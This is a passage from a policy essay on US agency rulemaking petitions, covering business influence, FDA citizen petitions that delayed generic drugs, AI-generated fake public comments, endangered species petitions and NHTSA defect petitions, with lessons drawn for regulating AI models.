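Among answered petitions, businesses as a whole had an estimated 40.9% chance of a grant, compared with 27.7% for everyone else. Among all petitions filed, the gap was relatively wider, at 26% against 15%, because the agencies left so many public interest petitions unanswered. Some of that difference may be due to timing, since businesses filed more of their petitions in the early years, which gave the agencies longer to answer them before the data ended.

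Businesses also asked for things that agencies were more willing to grant. With the type of petitioner held constant, a deregulatory request raised the chance of a grant by about 17 percentage points, and a substantive request lowered it by about 20. The percentages in the table do not adjust for this, so they mix the effect of who asked with the effect of what they asked for. Public interest groups and individuals mostly made pro-regulatory, substantive requests. Walters estimates that these petitions had just under a 16% chance of being granted, well below the average for all petitions.

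Agencies granted 44% of the petitions they answered from individual businesses that had filed at least one other petition during the period, compared with 27% for businesses that petitioned only once. The difference may reflect skill, or companies with a good case may be more likely to petition again. Companies that asked for stricter rules were more likely to get an answer than those that asked for looser ones, but less likely to have their petitions granted.

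Walters also compared how quickly agencies decided petitions, by modeling the chance that a pending petition would be decided at any given moment. Single businesses had a 68% higher chance of an answer than individuals, and larger companies got answers about twice as fast as smaller ones. Public interest groups' chance of a grant at any given moment was 113% higher than that of individuals, 108% higher than that of single businesses and 68% higher than that of industry associations.

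That result is less favorable to public interest groups than it sounds. When Walters runs the model separately for each group, the sample sizes match the number of petitions that agencies had answered or granted, so ignored petitions do not count as slow. The dozen public interest petitions that succeeded did so quickly, but agencies had not answered 43 others.

This makes it less likely that petitions could keep an AI rule up to date, because the agencies mostly modernised rules where a regulated company wanted a requirement eased. Someone who wants a compute threshold to cover more models is asking for a stricter rule. Their best chance would be to present the change as technical, with evidence that the rule no longer covers the kinds of models it used to.

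### Influence or capture?

Walters tests for capture with three questions borrowed from the political scientist Susan Webb Yackee, and finds capture only if the answer to all three is yes. Does one group lobby more than the others? Is that group consistently influential? If so, do officials move towards its preferences even when technical evidence points in another direction?

Companies and industry associations together filed 59% of the petitions, and public interest groups and individuals filed 41%. Walters argues that companies and associations want different things and should not count as one group. Counted separately, single companies filed 34% of the petitions, public interest groups 27%, associations 25% and individuals 14%. He then notes that public interest groups and individuals together filed more than either kind of business, but this comparison is lopsided because it splits one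 side and combines the other. Walters acknowledges that whether businesses filed the most petitions depends on how one defines business interests.

He argues that no group was consistently the most influential. Individuals got the most answers, associations got the most grants, and public interest groups got the fastest ones. Public interest groups were also the only type more likely than individuals to end up with a final rule. But that estimate covers 171 petitions, close to the number the agencies answered, so it too appears to leave out the petitions they ignored. Most of the evidence that public interest groups kept pace with business depends on leaving out ignored petitions, and being ignored was the most common outcome for those groups.

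Walters finds no consistently influential group, so he does not ask whether officials followed one against the evidence. He also argues that if big companies were using petitions to burden their rivals, individual companies should do better than industry associations, and their requests for stricter rules should do better than their requests for looser ones. In fact, associations did better, and companies succeeded more often when they asked for looser rules.

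Walters accepts that the success of deregulatory requests is consistent in theory with corrosive capture, in which firms get rules weakened. He thinks it more likely that the agencies were sensibly correcting mistakes, since they favoured small technical fixes and turned down most petitions of every kind. He finds this restraint striking because petitions attract little publicity and an agency often hears only from the petitioner, so it could easily do companies favours.

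Walters is right that the agencies did not simply do what business wanted. They granted about a quarter of all business petitions, which is low if industry is supposed to control its regulators. But companies have other ways to reach officials. Walters cites research on hazardous air pollutants by Wagner, Barnes and Peters, who found that before the EPA published its proposals, regulated businesses sent it at least 170 times as many informal communications as public interest groups did. A company that can settle something over the phone has no reason to petition. Petitions may therefore be the requests officials had already resisted, in which case a low grant rate is weak evidence about business influence overall.

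Walters points out that his data also do not measure the public interest. Updating a list of obsolete child seats probably did the public no harm, while another technical amendment might open a loophole, but both would count as technical, deregulatory successes. Research on comments has the same difficulty. *Who Really Shapes SEC Rules?*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, compares the positions in comment letters with the text of the SEC's rules. It says that the results do not prove capture, because an agency may have good reasons for siding with one group repeatedly.

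The statistical results are also tentative. Only 63 petitions succeeded, and once Walters divides them by petitioner and type of request, some results rest on a handful of cases. His significance tests account for similarities among petitions to the same agency, but the method works well only with several dozen agencies, and he has three. With so few, chance differences can easily look significant. Grant rates varied by agency, from about 15% at the Consumer Product Safety Commission to 25% at NHTSA.

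The safest reading is that business had a moderate advantage, though its size depends on how one treats unanswered petitions. The data neither show capture nor rule it out. Walters's practical lesson holds despite these problems. He calls petitions "a two-way ratchet" because anything that gives campaigners a stronger right also strengthens the companies they oppose. Business lawyers noticed this after *Massachusetts v. EPA*. In 2009, one of them, Jeffrey Rosen, pointed out that companies could use the same route to seek simpler or cheaper rules.

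### What other agencies' records add

The political scientist David Nixon studied petitions to the FCC, where about half of all rulemakings began with a granted petition. According to Walters, Nixon found that established players had a clear advantage in getting the FCC to accept their proposals, which fits the finding that repeat players did better among single businesses. Nixon did not track what happened after petitions were granted or assess how important they were.

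*Dynamic Rulemaking* (Wagner, West and colleagues, 2016) examined rules that agencies had already made. It found 462 revisions to 183 rules at the EPA, the FCC and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration. Agencies often began revising a rule before it took effect. This undercuts the common assumption that agencies forget about rules once they publish them. It also matters for petition rights, because regulators may already be updating rules in ways outsiders don't notice.

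Walters, citing the published version of the research, reports that informal pressure from interest groups ranked second among the prompts for revisions and petitions third, ahead of court orders, Congress and presidential requests. Most of the lobbying and petitions came from regulated industries, which had the strongest incentive to keep the rules working well. Wagner and colleagues compare this process to fire alarm oversight, which lets agencies concentrate on rules that are causing trouble, but they warn that it may miss important issues and favour well-organised groups. They sampled revisions that happened, so their figures do not measure how many requests failed.

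The EPA would be the most useful agency to study, because environmental lawyers have put so much hope in petitions, but it has kept no full public record of them. According to Schwartz and Revesz's survey, the EPA received more than 200 petitions in 1986, and the reported number has since fallen, possibly because of underreporting.

Two partial counts of EPA petitions produced opposite results. Michael Livermore and Revesz found 38 petitions from 1999 to 2011 by searching the Federal Register, the EPA's website, legal databases and other online publications. Only five came from industry, and none of these asked for deregulation. Livermore and Revesz warned that they had probably missed some petitions.

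The second count comes from an internal EPA analysis, which the campaign group Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility (PEER) obtained during an unrelated lawsuit and published with *EPA Is Graveyard for Rulemaking Petitions*. It covered only the office that handles solid and hazardous waste. Of 50 petitions submitted since 1981, the office had fully addressed two. It had no record of any formal action on 34, and staff could not find copies of them. Industry groups had filed the vast majority.

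The contrast is probably due partly to which petitions become public. Walters says that the EPA usually publishes only the petitions it grants, and campaigners have good reason to publicise their own. A company seeking an exemption for its waste has less reason to, so a search of public sources would tend to find the environmental petitions and miss the industrial ones. The two counts also cover different offices and periods, which may explain part of the gap.

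PEER has an interest in the matter because it waited nearly two years for the EPA to answer its own petition on corrosive dust. Its figures also come from a single office, and "fully addressed" is a stricter standard than Walters's "answered". Still, the office had neglected industry's petitions along with everyone else's, which looks more like poor administration than favouritism, though an agency can't learn from lost petitions in either case.

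The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) keeps much better records, and its petitioners are quite different. It docketed 125 petitions from 1999 to 2014. Advocacy groups filed 69, individuals 28, private companies 15 and government bodies 13. The NRC counts the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's lobbying group, as an advocacy group. The institute's 14 petitions and the private companies' 15 bring the industry share to at least 23%, well under half the share Walters found for business.

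The NRC denied 60 of these petitions and took 33 into its rulemaking process. Another 30 were still open, and petitioners had withdrawn two. Nine led to changes in the regulations, though not always exactly those the petitioner wanted. Four of the nine came from campaign groups, including the Union of Concerned Scientists and Three Mile Island Alert, and three from state governments or an organisation of states. Only two came from a private company or the Nuclear Energy Institute. Three of the campaign groups' petitions contributed to the same 2009 rule, so the nine petitions led to seven final rules.

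The rate of rule changes was 7%, about half the rate in Walters's sample, but outsiders got most of the changes. One likely reason is that nuclear power has long had organised opponents with technical knowledge, as well as state governments with a direct stake in safety and waste. Staff and expertise may matter more than the procedure in determining who dominates a petition process.

Petitions to the NRC also followed events. The NRC docketed 26 petitions in 2011, the year of the Fukushima accident in Japan, and no more than 14 in any other year of the period. The agency had budgeted for an average of nine a year and described the increase as a significant strain on its resources.

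### What has happened since 2016

No later study appears to have followed US petitions from filing to final rule, as Walters did. Only the agencies themselves list the petitions they received after 2016, and nobody has yet turned those lists into comparable statistics.

Petitions to the NRC have become rare. The agency docketed three in 2018, according to its *Petition for Rulemaking Dockets for 2018*. It denied one, took one into a rulemaking and partly considered the third. Its 2024 list had two by that October, including one about returning a decommissioned plant to operation. It docketed only one in 2025, on industry codes and standards, and that petition was still open in August 2026. These numbers are too small to show whether the NRC has become more or less responsive.

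The SEC is much busier. It listed at least five petitions dated between 1 May and 7 June 2026, on subjects from whistleblower awards to how companies report their cloud revenue. Its public list names the petitioners and, for many entries, links to comments from others. Of five consecutive recent petitions, three came from named individuals, one from academics and one from three trade associations. This is a small sample, but the names and dates, together with the SEC's decisions, would give a researcher most of what they need to repeat Walters's work at a fourth agency.

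Recent research on the SEC has instead concentrated on comments. *SEC Rulemaking* (2025) uses large language models to analyse 84,826 comments and 5,700 memoranda of meetings with people who wanted to influence the rules. It covers 512 rulemaking proceedings from 1995 to 2025 and looks for links between this input and the SEC's decision to adopt a rule. Because the paper covers only proceedings that had already begun, it cannot show whose requests persuade the SEC to start one, or how many requests the SEC turns away.

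Walters's figures also predate the court rulings for Coinbase and Thrivent. Agencies may now write longer refusals and take longer to answer, since giving proper reasons takes more work than citing a full agenda.

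## Can petitions be used to delay or swamp a regulator?

The more work an agency has to put into each answer, the more a petitioner may gain just by making it answer. The best-documented abuse of a US petition right was by makers of brand-name drugs, who petitioned the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) not to approve cheaper generic copies of their drugs. They could keep the market to themselves for as long as work on the reply delayed approval.

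The FDA's citizen petition is broader than the APA's petition procedure. A petitioner can ask the agency to change a rule or to "take or refrain from taking any other form of administrative action", so a company can object to the approval of a single rival product. The FDA created the procedure in the 1970s. According to *Empirical Evidence of Drug Pricing Games* (Feldman, Frondorf and colleagues, 2017), the idea was that public participation would stop industries from capturing their regulators.

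### How a petition holds up a generic drug

A generic manufacturer can file a shortened application without repeating the original drug's clinical trials. It has to show that its version is bioequivalent, meaning that it delivers the same amount of the active ingredient to the body at the same rate. The brand-name manufacturer then petitions the FDA, often arguing that the agency should require more tests before approving any generic. Reviewers from several disciplines may have to study the petition. *Citizen Petitions* (Carrier and Minniti, 2016) points out that the FDA cannot approve a generic while it still doubts that the drug is bioequivalent. The brand-name manufacturer can also challenge the denial of its petition in court, so the FDA has a reason to wait and announce the denial and the approval together.

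Even a short delay in generic competition is valuable to the maker of the original drug. The first generic usually sells for 5% to 25% less than the original, a second brings the price down to about half the original's, and six or more bring it down to a quarter. The original loses between 45% and 90% of its market share within a year. For a drug that earns $1 billion a year, three more months of sales are worth about $250 million, so a petition can pay for itself even if the company expects the regulator to deny it.

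Some petitions asked for things the FDA already required. In 2009 the agency answered one about Argatroban, a drug that prevents blood clots, by granting the request "to the extent it is consistent with our current policies". This gave the petitioner nothing new, but FDA staff still had to write the reply.

### The 2007 law

The FDA originally had no deadline for these replies. Feldman and colleagues cite the sleeping pill Ambien, where a petition held up a generic for more than three years at a cost of $3.1 billion. In 2007 Congress added section 505(q) to the federal drug statute, with four main changes:

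- The FDA may not delay a generic because of a petition unless it finds that a delay is necessary to protect public health.
- It must answer within 180 days, which Congress cut to 150 in 2012. It cannot extend the deadline, even if the petitioner agrees.
- Petitioners must certify that they did not hold the petition back, and state when they learned of the problem.
- The FDA can reject a petition outright if its main purpose is delay and it raises no valid scientific or regulatory issue on its face.

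The FDA found the test for rejecting a petition outright "extremely difficult to meet" and had not rejected any that way by 2014. The deadline for answering petitions worked better, because a single petition could no longer block a drug for years. But companies could file several in a row. Teva filed eight about its multiple sclerosis drug Copaxone between 2008 and 2015, two of them more than 130 pages long. The FDA denied all eight, the last on the day it approved a competitor's version.

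Punishing such behaviour afterwards has proved difficult. In 2017 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, sued Shire ViroPharma, alleging that 43 of the company's filings had protected the antibiotic Vancocin from generics. The courts dismissed the case because the conduct had ended years earlier and the FTC had used a power that covers only current or imminent violations. US law also protects petitioning from most competition claims unless the petition is a sham. In *The Innovation/Access Tradeoff, Part 1000*, Carrier supports the Stop STALLING Act, a bill that would give the FTC clearer authority over abusive petitions.

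### What the studies show about motive

Feldman and colleagues examined all 1,790 citizen petitions that the FDA received from 2000 to 2012 and found 249 that could have delayed a generic drug. Of these, two were from 2000 and 28 were from 2012. They sorted the petitions by subject, without judging whether the concerns were justified.

Carrier and Minniti studied the 124 petitions from 2011 to 2015 that section 505(q) covers. Brand-name companies filed 92% of them. The FDA decided 109 on the merits, granting nine and denying 100. Carrier had previously found that the FDA denied 81% of a wider set of petitions from 2001 to 2010.

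The FDA's figures look less one-sided. By September 2023 it had resolved 265 of these petitions, according to its *Sixteenth Annual Report on Delays in Approvals of Applications*. It denied 71%, granted 4% and split its decision on 22%, and petitioners withdrew the rest. Much of the gap between these figures and Carrier and Minniti's comes from the split decisions. Carrier and Minniti read 23 of them and counted 17 as denials because the part the FDA granted changed nothing important. For instance, when two companies objected to generic versions of the eye medicine Restasis, the FDA agreed to disclose its testing methods but refused to require the extra tests they wanted.

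A high denial rate is weak evidence that petitioners acted in bad faith. *Petitioning the FDA to Improve Pharmaceutical, Device and Public Health Safety* reports that the FDA denied 87.3% of petitions from individuals, non-profit organisations and other public bodies from 2001 to 2013, and most of those petitioners were presumably not trying to protect a monopoly.

The timing of the petitions is more suspicious. In the 158 cases where Feldman and colleagues could compare the petition date with the generic's approval date, 21% of the petitions came in the last six months before approval and 49% in the last eighteen, although approval took about four years on average. A company with an honest concern about how the FDA tests copies of its drug could usually have raised it earlier. Carrier and Minniti found that 39% of the brand-name products had a petition filed within six months of the expiry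 of a patent or other exclusive right. The FDA denied 49 of those 50 petitions. But drugs often have several patents with different expiry dates, so some petitions would fall close to one by chance, and the study does not estimate how many.

Carrier and Minniti also found six generics that the FDA approved on the day it denied a petition against them, and 17 more that it approved within a month. The FDA may have held these drugs back until it had dealt with the petitions, or it may have timed its replies to match approvals that were not ready any sooner. In 2016 a federal appeals court refused to treat a same-day decision as proof that a petition was a sham.

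Feldman and colleagues' conclusion that the 2007 law failed is harder to support. After the law, companies filed 46% of petitions in the final year before approval, up from 28%. But Feldman and colleagues acknowledge that faster replies to petitions would by themselves cause part of that increase, since approval could now follow sooner after filing. They also found that applications facing petitions took slightly longer after 2007, about 17 quarters instead of 16. Carrier and Minniti mention a growing backlog of generic applications at the FDA, which could explain the longer time even without petitions.

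The FDA reported that only six petitions delayed approvals from 2008 to 2014, by 9 to 138 days. It counts a delay only if the generic was otherwise ready for approval when the reply to the petition was due. This count leaves out time reviewers spent on petitions instead of applications, so six is a minimum. Neither study measures the total delay that petitions caused.

### Why the petitions became rarer

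Companies now file far fewer of these petitions. The FDA resolved 28 in fiscal year 2017 and three in 2023. It received four in 2023, and none delayed any of the 841 approvals that the law covers. The FDA must report to Congress every year, but in July 2026 the report for 2023 was still the newest on its list of *Annual CDER Reports to Congress*.

The FDA thinks its September 2019 guidance may have contributed to the decline. In it, the agency explained how it would recognise a petition meant mainly to cause delay, and warned that it would refer such cases to the FTC. The FDA's *Fifteenth Annual Report on Delays in Approvals of Applications* describes one referral. The agency received the petition in November 2021, answered it in five weeks and said the petition's main purpose appeared to be delay. The guidance cannot explain the whole decline, because resolutions had already dropped from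 21 to eight in the year before the final version came out, when companies had seen only a draft.

Companies may also have changed tactics. Feldman and colleagues think brand-name drug companies turned to petitions after courts began to restrict "pay-for-delay" deals, in which they paid generic manufacturers to stay off the market. More recently, *Serial patent litigation* describes companies filing one patent lawsuit after another. Astellas settled a case over its bladder drug Myrbetriq in 2020, then filed four more suits based on nearly identical patents.

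Congress wanted to stop companies from using up the agency's time, but the deadline also put other petitioners at a disadvantage. The FDA says the law makes it put petitions about generics ahead of other work, including petitions that raise safety concerns, and that it has met the deadlines partly by taking staff off other petitions.

### The coal ash petition

A petition can also help an agency act quickly on something it already wants to do. The EPA took four months to grant the electric utilities' petition against its 2015 coal ash rule, far less than the usual wait for an answer in Walters's study.

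The EPA needed little persuading, because President Trump had ordered federal agencies to look for rules to repeal or relax, and its administrator, Scott Pruitt, supported that policy. Pruitt had refused the chlorpyrifos petition less than two months before the utilities filed theirs. The looser rule of July 2018 gave utilities more time to close some ash ponds and let states suspend groundwater monitoring at some sites.

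The utilities' petition gave the EPA no new legal power, since the agency could have reopened the rule on its own. But the petition let officials present a political choice as a response to an outside request, with the arguments already written. The EPA might well have relaxed the rule anyway, perhaps a few months later, so the petition's effect is hard to measure.

It also did not protect the agency from the courts. In August 2018 the D.C. Circuit, ruling on challenges to the original 2015 rule, held that parts of it were too weak, including the provision that let utilities keep using unlined ponds until they leaked.

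The same thing could easily happen with AI rules. A regulator under pressure to raise a compute threshold could grant a developer's petition within months and leave a researcher's request for a lower threshold unanswered for years. Publishing the dates would reveal the difference but would not require officials to answer the researcher.

### AI-written filings

Teva could afford lawyers to write 130-page petitions, but AI systems now let almost anyone produce a long, competent filing in minutes. Petitioners do not have to tell US agencies whether they used AI, so there is no reliable count of AI-written petitions. Most of the evidence on AI-written filings concerns public comments and other kinds of application.

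In a 2021 recommendation on public comments, the Administrative Conference distinguished among mass campaigns, computer-generated comments and comments filed under someone else's name. A single campaign can involve all three. Filing under someone else's name is deceptive even if a person wrote the text, but real people can use AI to draft their own comments without deceiving anyone.

False names were a problem before modern AI. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike. The New York Attorney General later found that nearly 18 million were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies produced about 8.5 million of them, and a college student who opposed the repeal submitted another 7.7 million under invented names.

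AI made fake comments harder to recognise. In 2019 Max Weiss, a Harvard student, used a language model to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme. They made up more than half of the comments received, and people who tried to tell them from real ones did no better than chance. Weiss told the agency and withdrew the comments.

In 2025, opponents of proposed rules to phase out gas heaters used an AI-powered advocacy platform to send more than 20,000 comments to Southern California's air quality agency, the Los Angeles Times reported in 2026. The agency's board rejected the rules by seven votes to five that June. When staff contacted a small number of the people named on the comments, at least three said they had not written to the agency. That sample is too small to show how many comments were false, and the board may have voted the same way without the campaign.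 The staff's check does show that an agency can verify names, though slowly.

Honest applicants can overload an agency too. The US National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research, announced in July 2025 that some scientists had submitted more than 40 applications in a single round, some of which may have been written with AI. It limited each lead researcher to six applications a year and said it would not consider any that were substantially developed by AI. Few researchers had ever exceeded that limit.

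An agency could not easily copy that solution for petitions, because the APA gives the right to every interested person and does not limit how often they use it. A ban on AI drafting would also hurt individuals more than companies, which have lawyers. Someone like Justine May, the recreational vehicle owner, could use AI to find the relevant rule and draft an amendment. Easier drafting might bring in more petitions from individuals, who filed few of the petitions in Walters's study.

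A real name on a petition does not always reveal who is behind it. In April 2026 a Washington law firm petitioned the FDA on behalf of "an individual pharmaceutical company" that it did not name, according to FDA Law Blog's *CRL Release Update* (2026). That is legal, but an agency cannot judge what a company stands to gain without knowing which company it is.

### How many petitions would be too many?

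Agencies can answer similar comments together but must decide each petition separately, so far fewer petitions than comments can cause problems. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission called 26 petitions in one year a significant strain. One person with an AI system could now draft that many in a day.

AI also makes filings easier to sort. An agency could use language models, as the 2025 study of SEC rulemaking did, to find duplicates, summarise arguments and pick out evidence it has not seen. A hundred copies of a rejected petition need not take much more work than one, because the APA does not require an agency to explain a repeated denial again.

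Fifty new claims that are false but plausible could delay a regulator more than fifty thousand copied letters, because each takes much more work to check. Suppose a petitioner says that a model trained below the compute threshold gave useful help with a biological weapon, and attaches test results. Software can summarise the claim, but officials need access to the model and expert staff to find out whether it is true. If they refuse the petition without examining the claim, a court may send the decision back, as happened to the SEC with Coinbase.

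### Where delay would pay in AI regulation

Drug companies profited because a pending petition could hold up a competitor's approval. An ordinary petition to change a rule has no such effect, because the rule stays in force while the agency decides. A developer who wants a higher compute threshold must keep complying with the current one, and so gains nothing from a slow answer.

Most AI systems do not need a regulator's approval before release. Medical devices are an exception, and the FDA has already received a petition about AI radiology devices. If a government began to license the most capable models, a developer could petition against a rival's licence shortly before launch, claiming that the model was dangerous. Officials would find it hard to dismiss the claim quickly, because tests for dangerous abilities are less settled than the bioequivalence tests used for generic drugs. Even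 a few months' delay would help the petitioner, because competitors release new models so often.

Feldman and colleagues propose a "band plays on" rule for petitions against generic drugs. The FDA would approve a generic on its normal schedule and deal with the petition separately, since the original drug is already on the market with the same alleged problem. This reasoning does not apply well to a new AI model, which may have abilities that no earlier model had. A regulator would sometimes be right to wait, so it would have to judge each claim on its merits.

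Developers could also benefit from delay when a regulator plans to tighten a rule. They could file a series of petitions proposing other ways to measure capability, each reasonable enough to need an answer. The petitions would not legally suspend the regulator's plan, but the same few specialists would probably have to work on both the petitions and the plan. A deadline for answering every petition could make this worse, as it did at the FDA, where staff put drug companies' petitions ahead of other people's safety concerns.

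## Do petitions tell regulators something they did not know?

Drug companies' petitions took up the FDA's time and rarely persuaded it. Wildlife petitions are a better test of whether outsiders can bring an agency new information, because a local botanist may know more about a rare plant than any official does. Two researchers have compared the species that citizens chose with those the government chose.

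### How a citizen gets a species protected

The Endangered Species Act of 1973 protects only species that officials have listed as endangered or threatened. The Fish and Wildlife Service, part of the Interior Department, handles land and freshwater species. Listing an animal makes it illegal to kill or harm it, and federal agencies must avoid projects that would jeopardize the species. In 1978 the Supreme Court blocked a nearly finished dam in Tennessee because it would have flooded the only known habitat of the snail darter, a small fish.

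The Service can propose a species itself, or a member of the public can petition it to add a species or remove one. The U.S. Code's *Determination of endangered species and threatened species* sets the deadlines that follow a petition:

- Within 90 days, where practicable, the Service must decide whether the petition presents substantial information that the change may be warranted. If it does not, the petition ends there, though the petitioner can challenge that decision in court.
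- Within 12 months of receiving a petition that passes this screen, the Service must decide whether the change is warranted, not warranted, or "warranted but precluded" by work on other species.
- If the change is warranted, the Service must promptly propose a rule. It then has a year to adopt or withdraw the proposal, plus up to six months if there is substantial disagreement about the data.

A species that is "warranted but precluded" joins a waiting list, and the Service must review it every year. The Service can use this category only if it is making "expeditious progress" on other species.

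*Endless War or End This War?* (Benjamin Jesup, 2013) reports that Congress added most of these deadlines in 1982, after the Reagan administration had listed only two species in its first year. Jesup, an Interior Department lawyer who worked on listing cases for years, notes that the 12-month deadline is absolute but the 90-day one is not, and that the Service has no deadline for proposing a species on its own initiative.

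Anyone can sue when the Service misses a deadline on a wildlife petition. A wildlife petitioner can usually point to a date that has passed, whereas someone who petitions under the APA has to persuade judges that a delay is unreasonable. The Service also has much narrower grounds for its decision. It must use only the best scientific and commercial data, and cannot refuse to list a species because protecting it would be expensive.

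The northern spotted owl, which lives in the old forests of the Pacific Northwest, shows how these rules work together. In 1987, campaigners petitioned the Service to list the owl, which would have restricted logging across the region. The Service refused, then asked a court to defer to its expert judgement. The judge found no analysis behind the refusal and sent the decision back, and the Service listed the owl in June 1990.

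### Do citizens choose the right species?

Critics complain that petitions pull officials away from the species that experts would put first. Some also suspect that campaigners choose species because protecting them could stop a housing estate or a mine. Researchers can test both complaints because the Service scores every listed species by how threatened it is.

*Officious Intermeddlers or Citizen Experts?* (Biber and Brosi, 2010) used these scores to compare species that outsiders had petitioned or sued over with other species. The outsiders' species were at least as deserving of protection. In *Petitions, agency expertise and dispersed information in environmental law* (Legal Planet, 2010), Biber wrote that outsiders may even have done slightly better than the Service, but that this difference was not statistically significant. The only significant difference was that species involved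 in lawsuits were much more likely to conflict with development.

Two years later the pair published a larger analysis in the journal *Science*, covering 913 species listed from 1986 onwards. They took three measures from the Service's scoring system: the degree of threat, whether protection conflicted with development, and whether the listing covered a full species or only a subspecies or local population. Critics regard subspecies listings as a sign of political motives, because campaigners can pick whichever population lives where a project is planned.

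The table compares each group with all the other species. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if there were no real difference.

| Group | More threatened? | More often in conflict with development? | More often subspecies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petition, lawsuit or both | Yes (p = 0.0005) | Yes (p = 0.0012) | Yes (p = 0.0053) |
| Petition | No clear difference (p = 0.093) | Yes (p < 0.0001) | Yes (p = 0.0006) |
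| Lawsuit | Yes (p = 0.0027) | No clear difference (p = 0.19) | Borderline (p = 0.057) |

Citizens did choose more species that stood in the way of development, as the critics suspected. But among species in conflict with development, the citizens' choices were more threatened than the Service's (p = 0.046), the opposite of what we would expect if citizens were using weak cases as a pretext. The Pacific Legal Foundation, which litigates for property owners, was not persuaded. Its lawyer Schiff responded to the study in *Does "democracy" help the Endangered Species Act?* (2012), and Biber replied in Legal Planet's *On "pretextual" listings of species for protection under the Endangered Species Act* (2012) that the foundation had seriously misread it. A petitioner's motive matters less here than it does at the FDA, because it has no bearing on whether a species is in danger.

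The evidence is better for lawsuits than for petitions. Species that citizens petitioned for were about as threatened as the others, while those they sued over were clearly more threatened. The 2010 study found that lawsuits pick out politically awkward species, but the 2012 study found that petitions do.

Both studies include only species that the Service eventually listed, since only those have threat scores. They therefore leave out failed petitions, which would include the weakest ones. Brosi and Biber checked for this and found that the Service had listed a higher proportion of petitioned species than of species on its own candidate list, although differences in the data prevented a statistical test. The Service assigned the threat scores itself, but they did not differ systematically from those of a conservation non-profit.

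Biber explains the results by arguing that knowledge about wildlife is widely scattered. The United States has more than 100,000 species of plants and animals, and few people know much about any one of them. Petitions may bring those people's knowledge to the Service.

The results could also mean that the Service already knew about many of these species and was doing nothing. Jesup cites a 1990 audit that found 601 species on the Service's candidate list and another 3,033 for which it needed more data. A petition with field evidence could tell officials something new about the 3,033, but for the 601 it could only press them to act on what they knew. The two studies do not separate these effects, so they are good evidence that outsiders choose species well but weaker evidence that they supply new facts.

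Henschen and McLauchlan (2020), in *Maintaining the integrity of democratic principles with Congressional remedies*, followed the Service's responses to 127 petitions to list or delist animals over 12 years. Because they started from the petitions, they avoided counting only successes. But they judged the responses by accountability, responsiveness and responsibility, and did not set out to measure what officials learned.

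### Mass petitions

Some petitions have covered hundreds of species. In the summer of 2007 the campaign group WildEarth Guardians petitioned for 475 species in the Southwest and another 206 in the Mountain-Prairie region. It supplied little evidence of its own and referred officials to NatureServe, a non-profit database. In April 2010 the Center for Biological Diversity, another campaign group, petitioned for 404 aquatic species in the Southeast and supplied 1,145 pages of detailed information.

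Jesup reports that 96 of the Guardians' 681 species (14%) passed the Service's first screen, compared with 374 of the Center's 404 (93%). The comparison is rough because the species differed, but it suggests that petitioners who gather evidence are far more useful than those who point to a database the Service can already read.

Even the good petitions took a lot of money and work to answer. The Service had just begun to free up money to propose species from its own waiting list when the Guardians' petitions arrived. It worked on the petitions instead, because their deadlines were the easiest for courts to enforce. According to Jesup, the campaigners thereby delayed protection for species they considered more urgent. Gary Frazer, a senior Service official, made a similar complaint to Nature (2012) about a petition for 53 amphibians and reptiles. He called citizen involvement essential, but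 said that the staff who knew the species were scattered across the country and that coordinating even the first review took a lot of work.

The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service and the two groups settled many of their lawsuits in 2011. The Service agreed to decide on hundreds of waiting species by 2017 in return for some relief from litigation. Jesup says that in the next year and a half, lawsuits over deadlines fell sharply and the Service made listing decisions at the highest rate in fifteen years. A larger budget during the 2000s had helped too. Congress capped the Service's spending on petitions in 2012, and new regulations in 2016 limited each petition to one species. The Service said it wanted petitions with better and more specific content, but still called the process "a central feature of the Act".

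Puckett, Kesler and Greenwald's *Taxa, petitioning agency, and lawsuits affect time spent awaiting listing* (2016) found that petitions and bigger budgets both helped move species through the listing process. The average wait was still more than 12 years, against a legal maximum of about two, according to *Study* (2016) by the Center for Biological Diversity, where Greenwald works. Species that became the subject of a lawsuit over a proposed rule had already waited about four years longer than the rest. Campaigners were probably suing over the worst delays, so comparing waiting times alone would make lawsuits appear to slow listing.

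An unwilling administration can still stop the process near the end. Greenwald told Common Dreams that the Service listed no species in 2025, the first such year since 1981. In 2026 the Service announced that ten more species had passed the first screen, including the gray cat's eye, a dune plant in Washington State. The Center had sued over that plant's missed 90-day deadline the previous November, according to Bloomberg Law's *Wildlife Agency Sued for Delay in Dune Plant Listing Decision* (2025). The ten joined a backlog of roughly 400 species, according to Maine Morning Star's *Record low number of threatened species get new protections under Trump* (2026).

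### Petitions about vehicle defects

Car owners can petition NHTSA, the road safety agency, to investigate a suspected safety defect. The agency must grant or deny the request within 120 days and publish its reasons if it refuses. A grant opens an investigation that may lead to a recall. These petitions differ from the ones Walters counted, which asked NHTSA to change its rules. Owners send NHTSA only a handful of defect petitions a year, compared with tens of thousands of ordinary complaints.

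In December 2025, NHTSA opened a review of about 179,000 Tesla Model 3 cars from the 2022 model year, after an owner petitioned about the emergency door release. The owner had escaped from a burning Model 3 by breaking a rear window with his legs, and said that the mechanical release was hidden and unlabelled. NHTSA's engineers could have found the release by inspecting a parked car, but the owner could tell them how hard it was to find in a fire. The warning was not entirely new, though, because NHTSA had begun investigating the Tesla Model Y's electronic door handles three months earlier.

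An earlier Tesla petition turned out to be a false alarm. The petitioner, an investor who had bet against Tesla's shares, collected more than 200 owners' complaints, many of them about cars that had supposedly accelerated by themselves. NHTSA examined the data recorded in the cars and concluded in January 2021 that drivers had pressed the wrong pedal. Because NHTSA could obtain these records, which the petitioner did not have, it could check the claim regardless of the petitioner's financial motive.

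Petitioners have little recourse when NHTSA denies their requests. In *Center for Auto Safety v. Dole* (1988), the D.C. Circuit held that courts could not review the agency's refusal to reopen an investigation into Ford vehicles, because agencies have wide discretion over enforcement.

### The fluoride petition

Petitioners have much stronger rights under section 21 of the Toxic Substances Control Act, the main US law on industrial chemicals. Anyone may petition the EPA to start making a rule restricting a chemical, and the agency has 90 days to answer. If it refuses or does not reply, the petitioner can sue in federal trial court. The judge hears the evidence afresh instead of asking whether the refusal was reasonable. If the petitioner proves that the chemical poses an unreasonable risk, regardless of what controlling it would cost, the court must order the EPA to start a rulemaking. The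 judge can allow a delay for lack of staff only after finding that the EPA is already dealing with greater risks.

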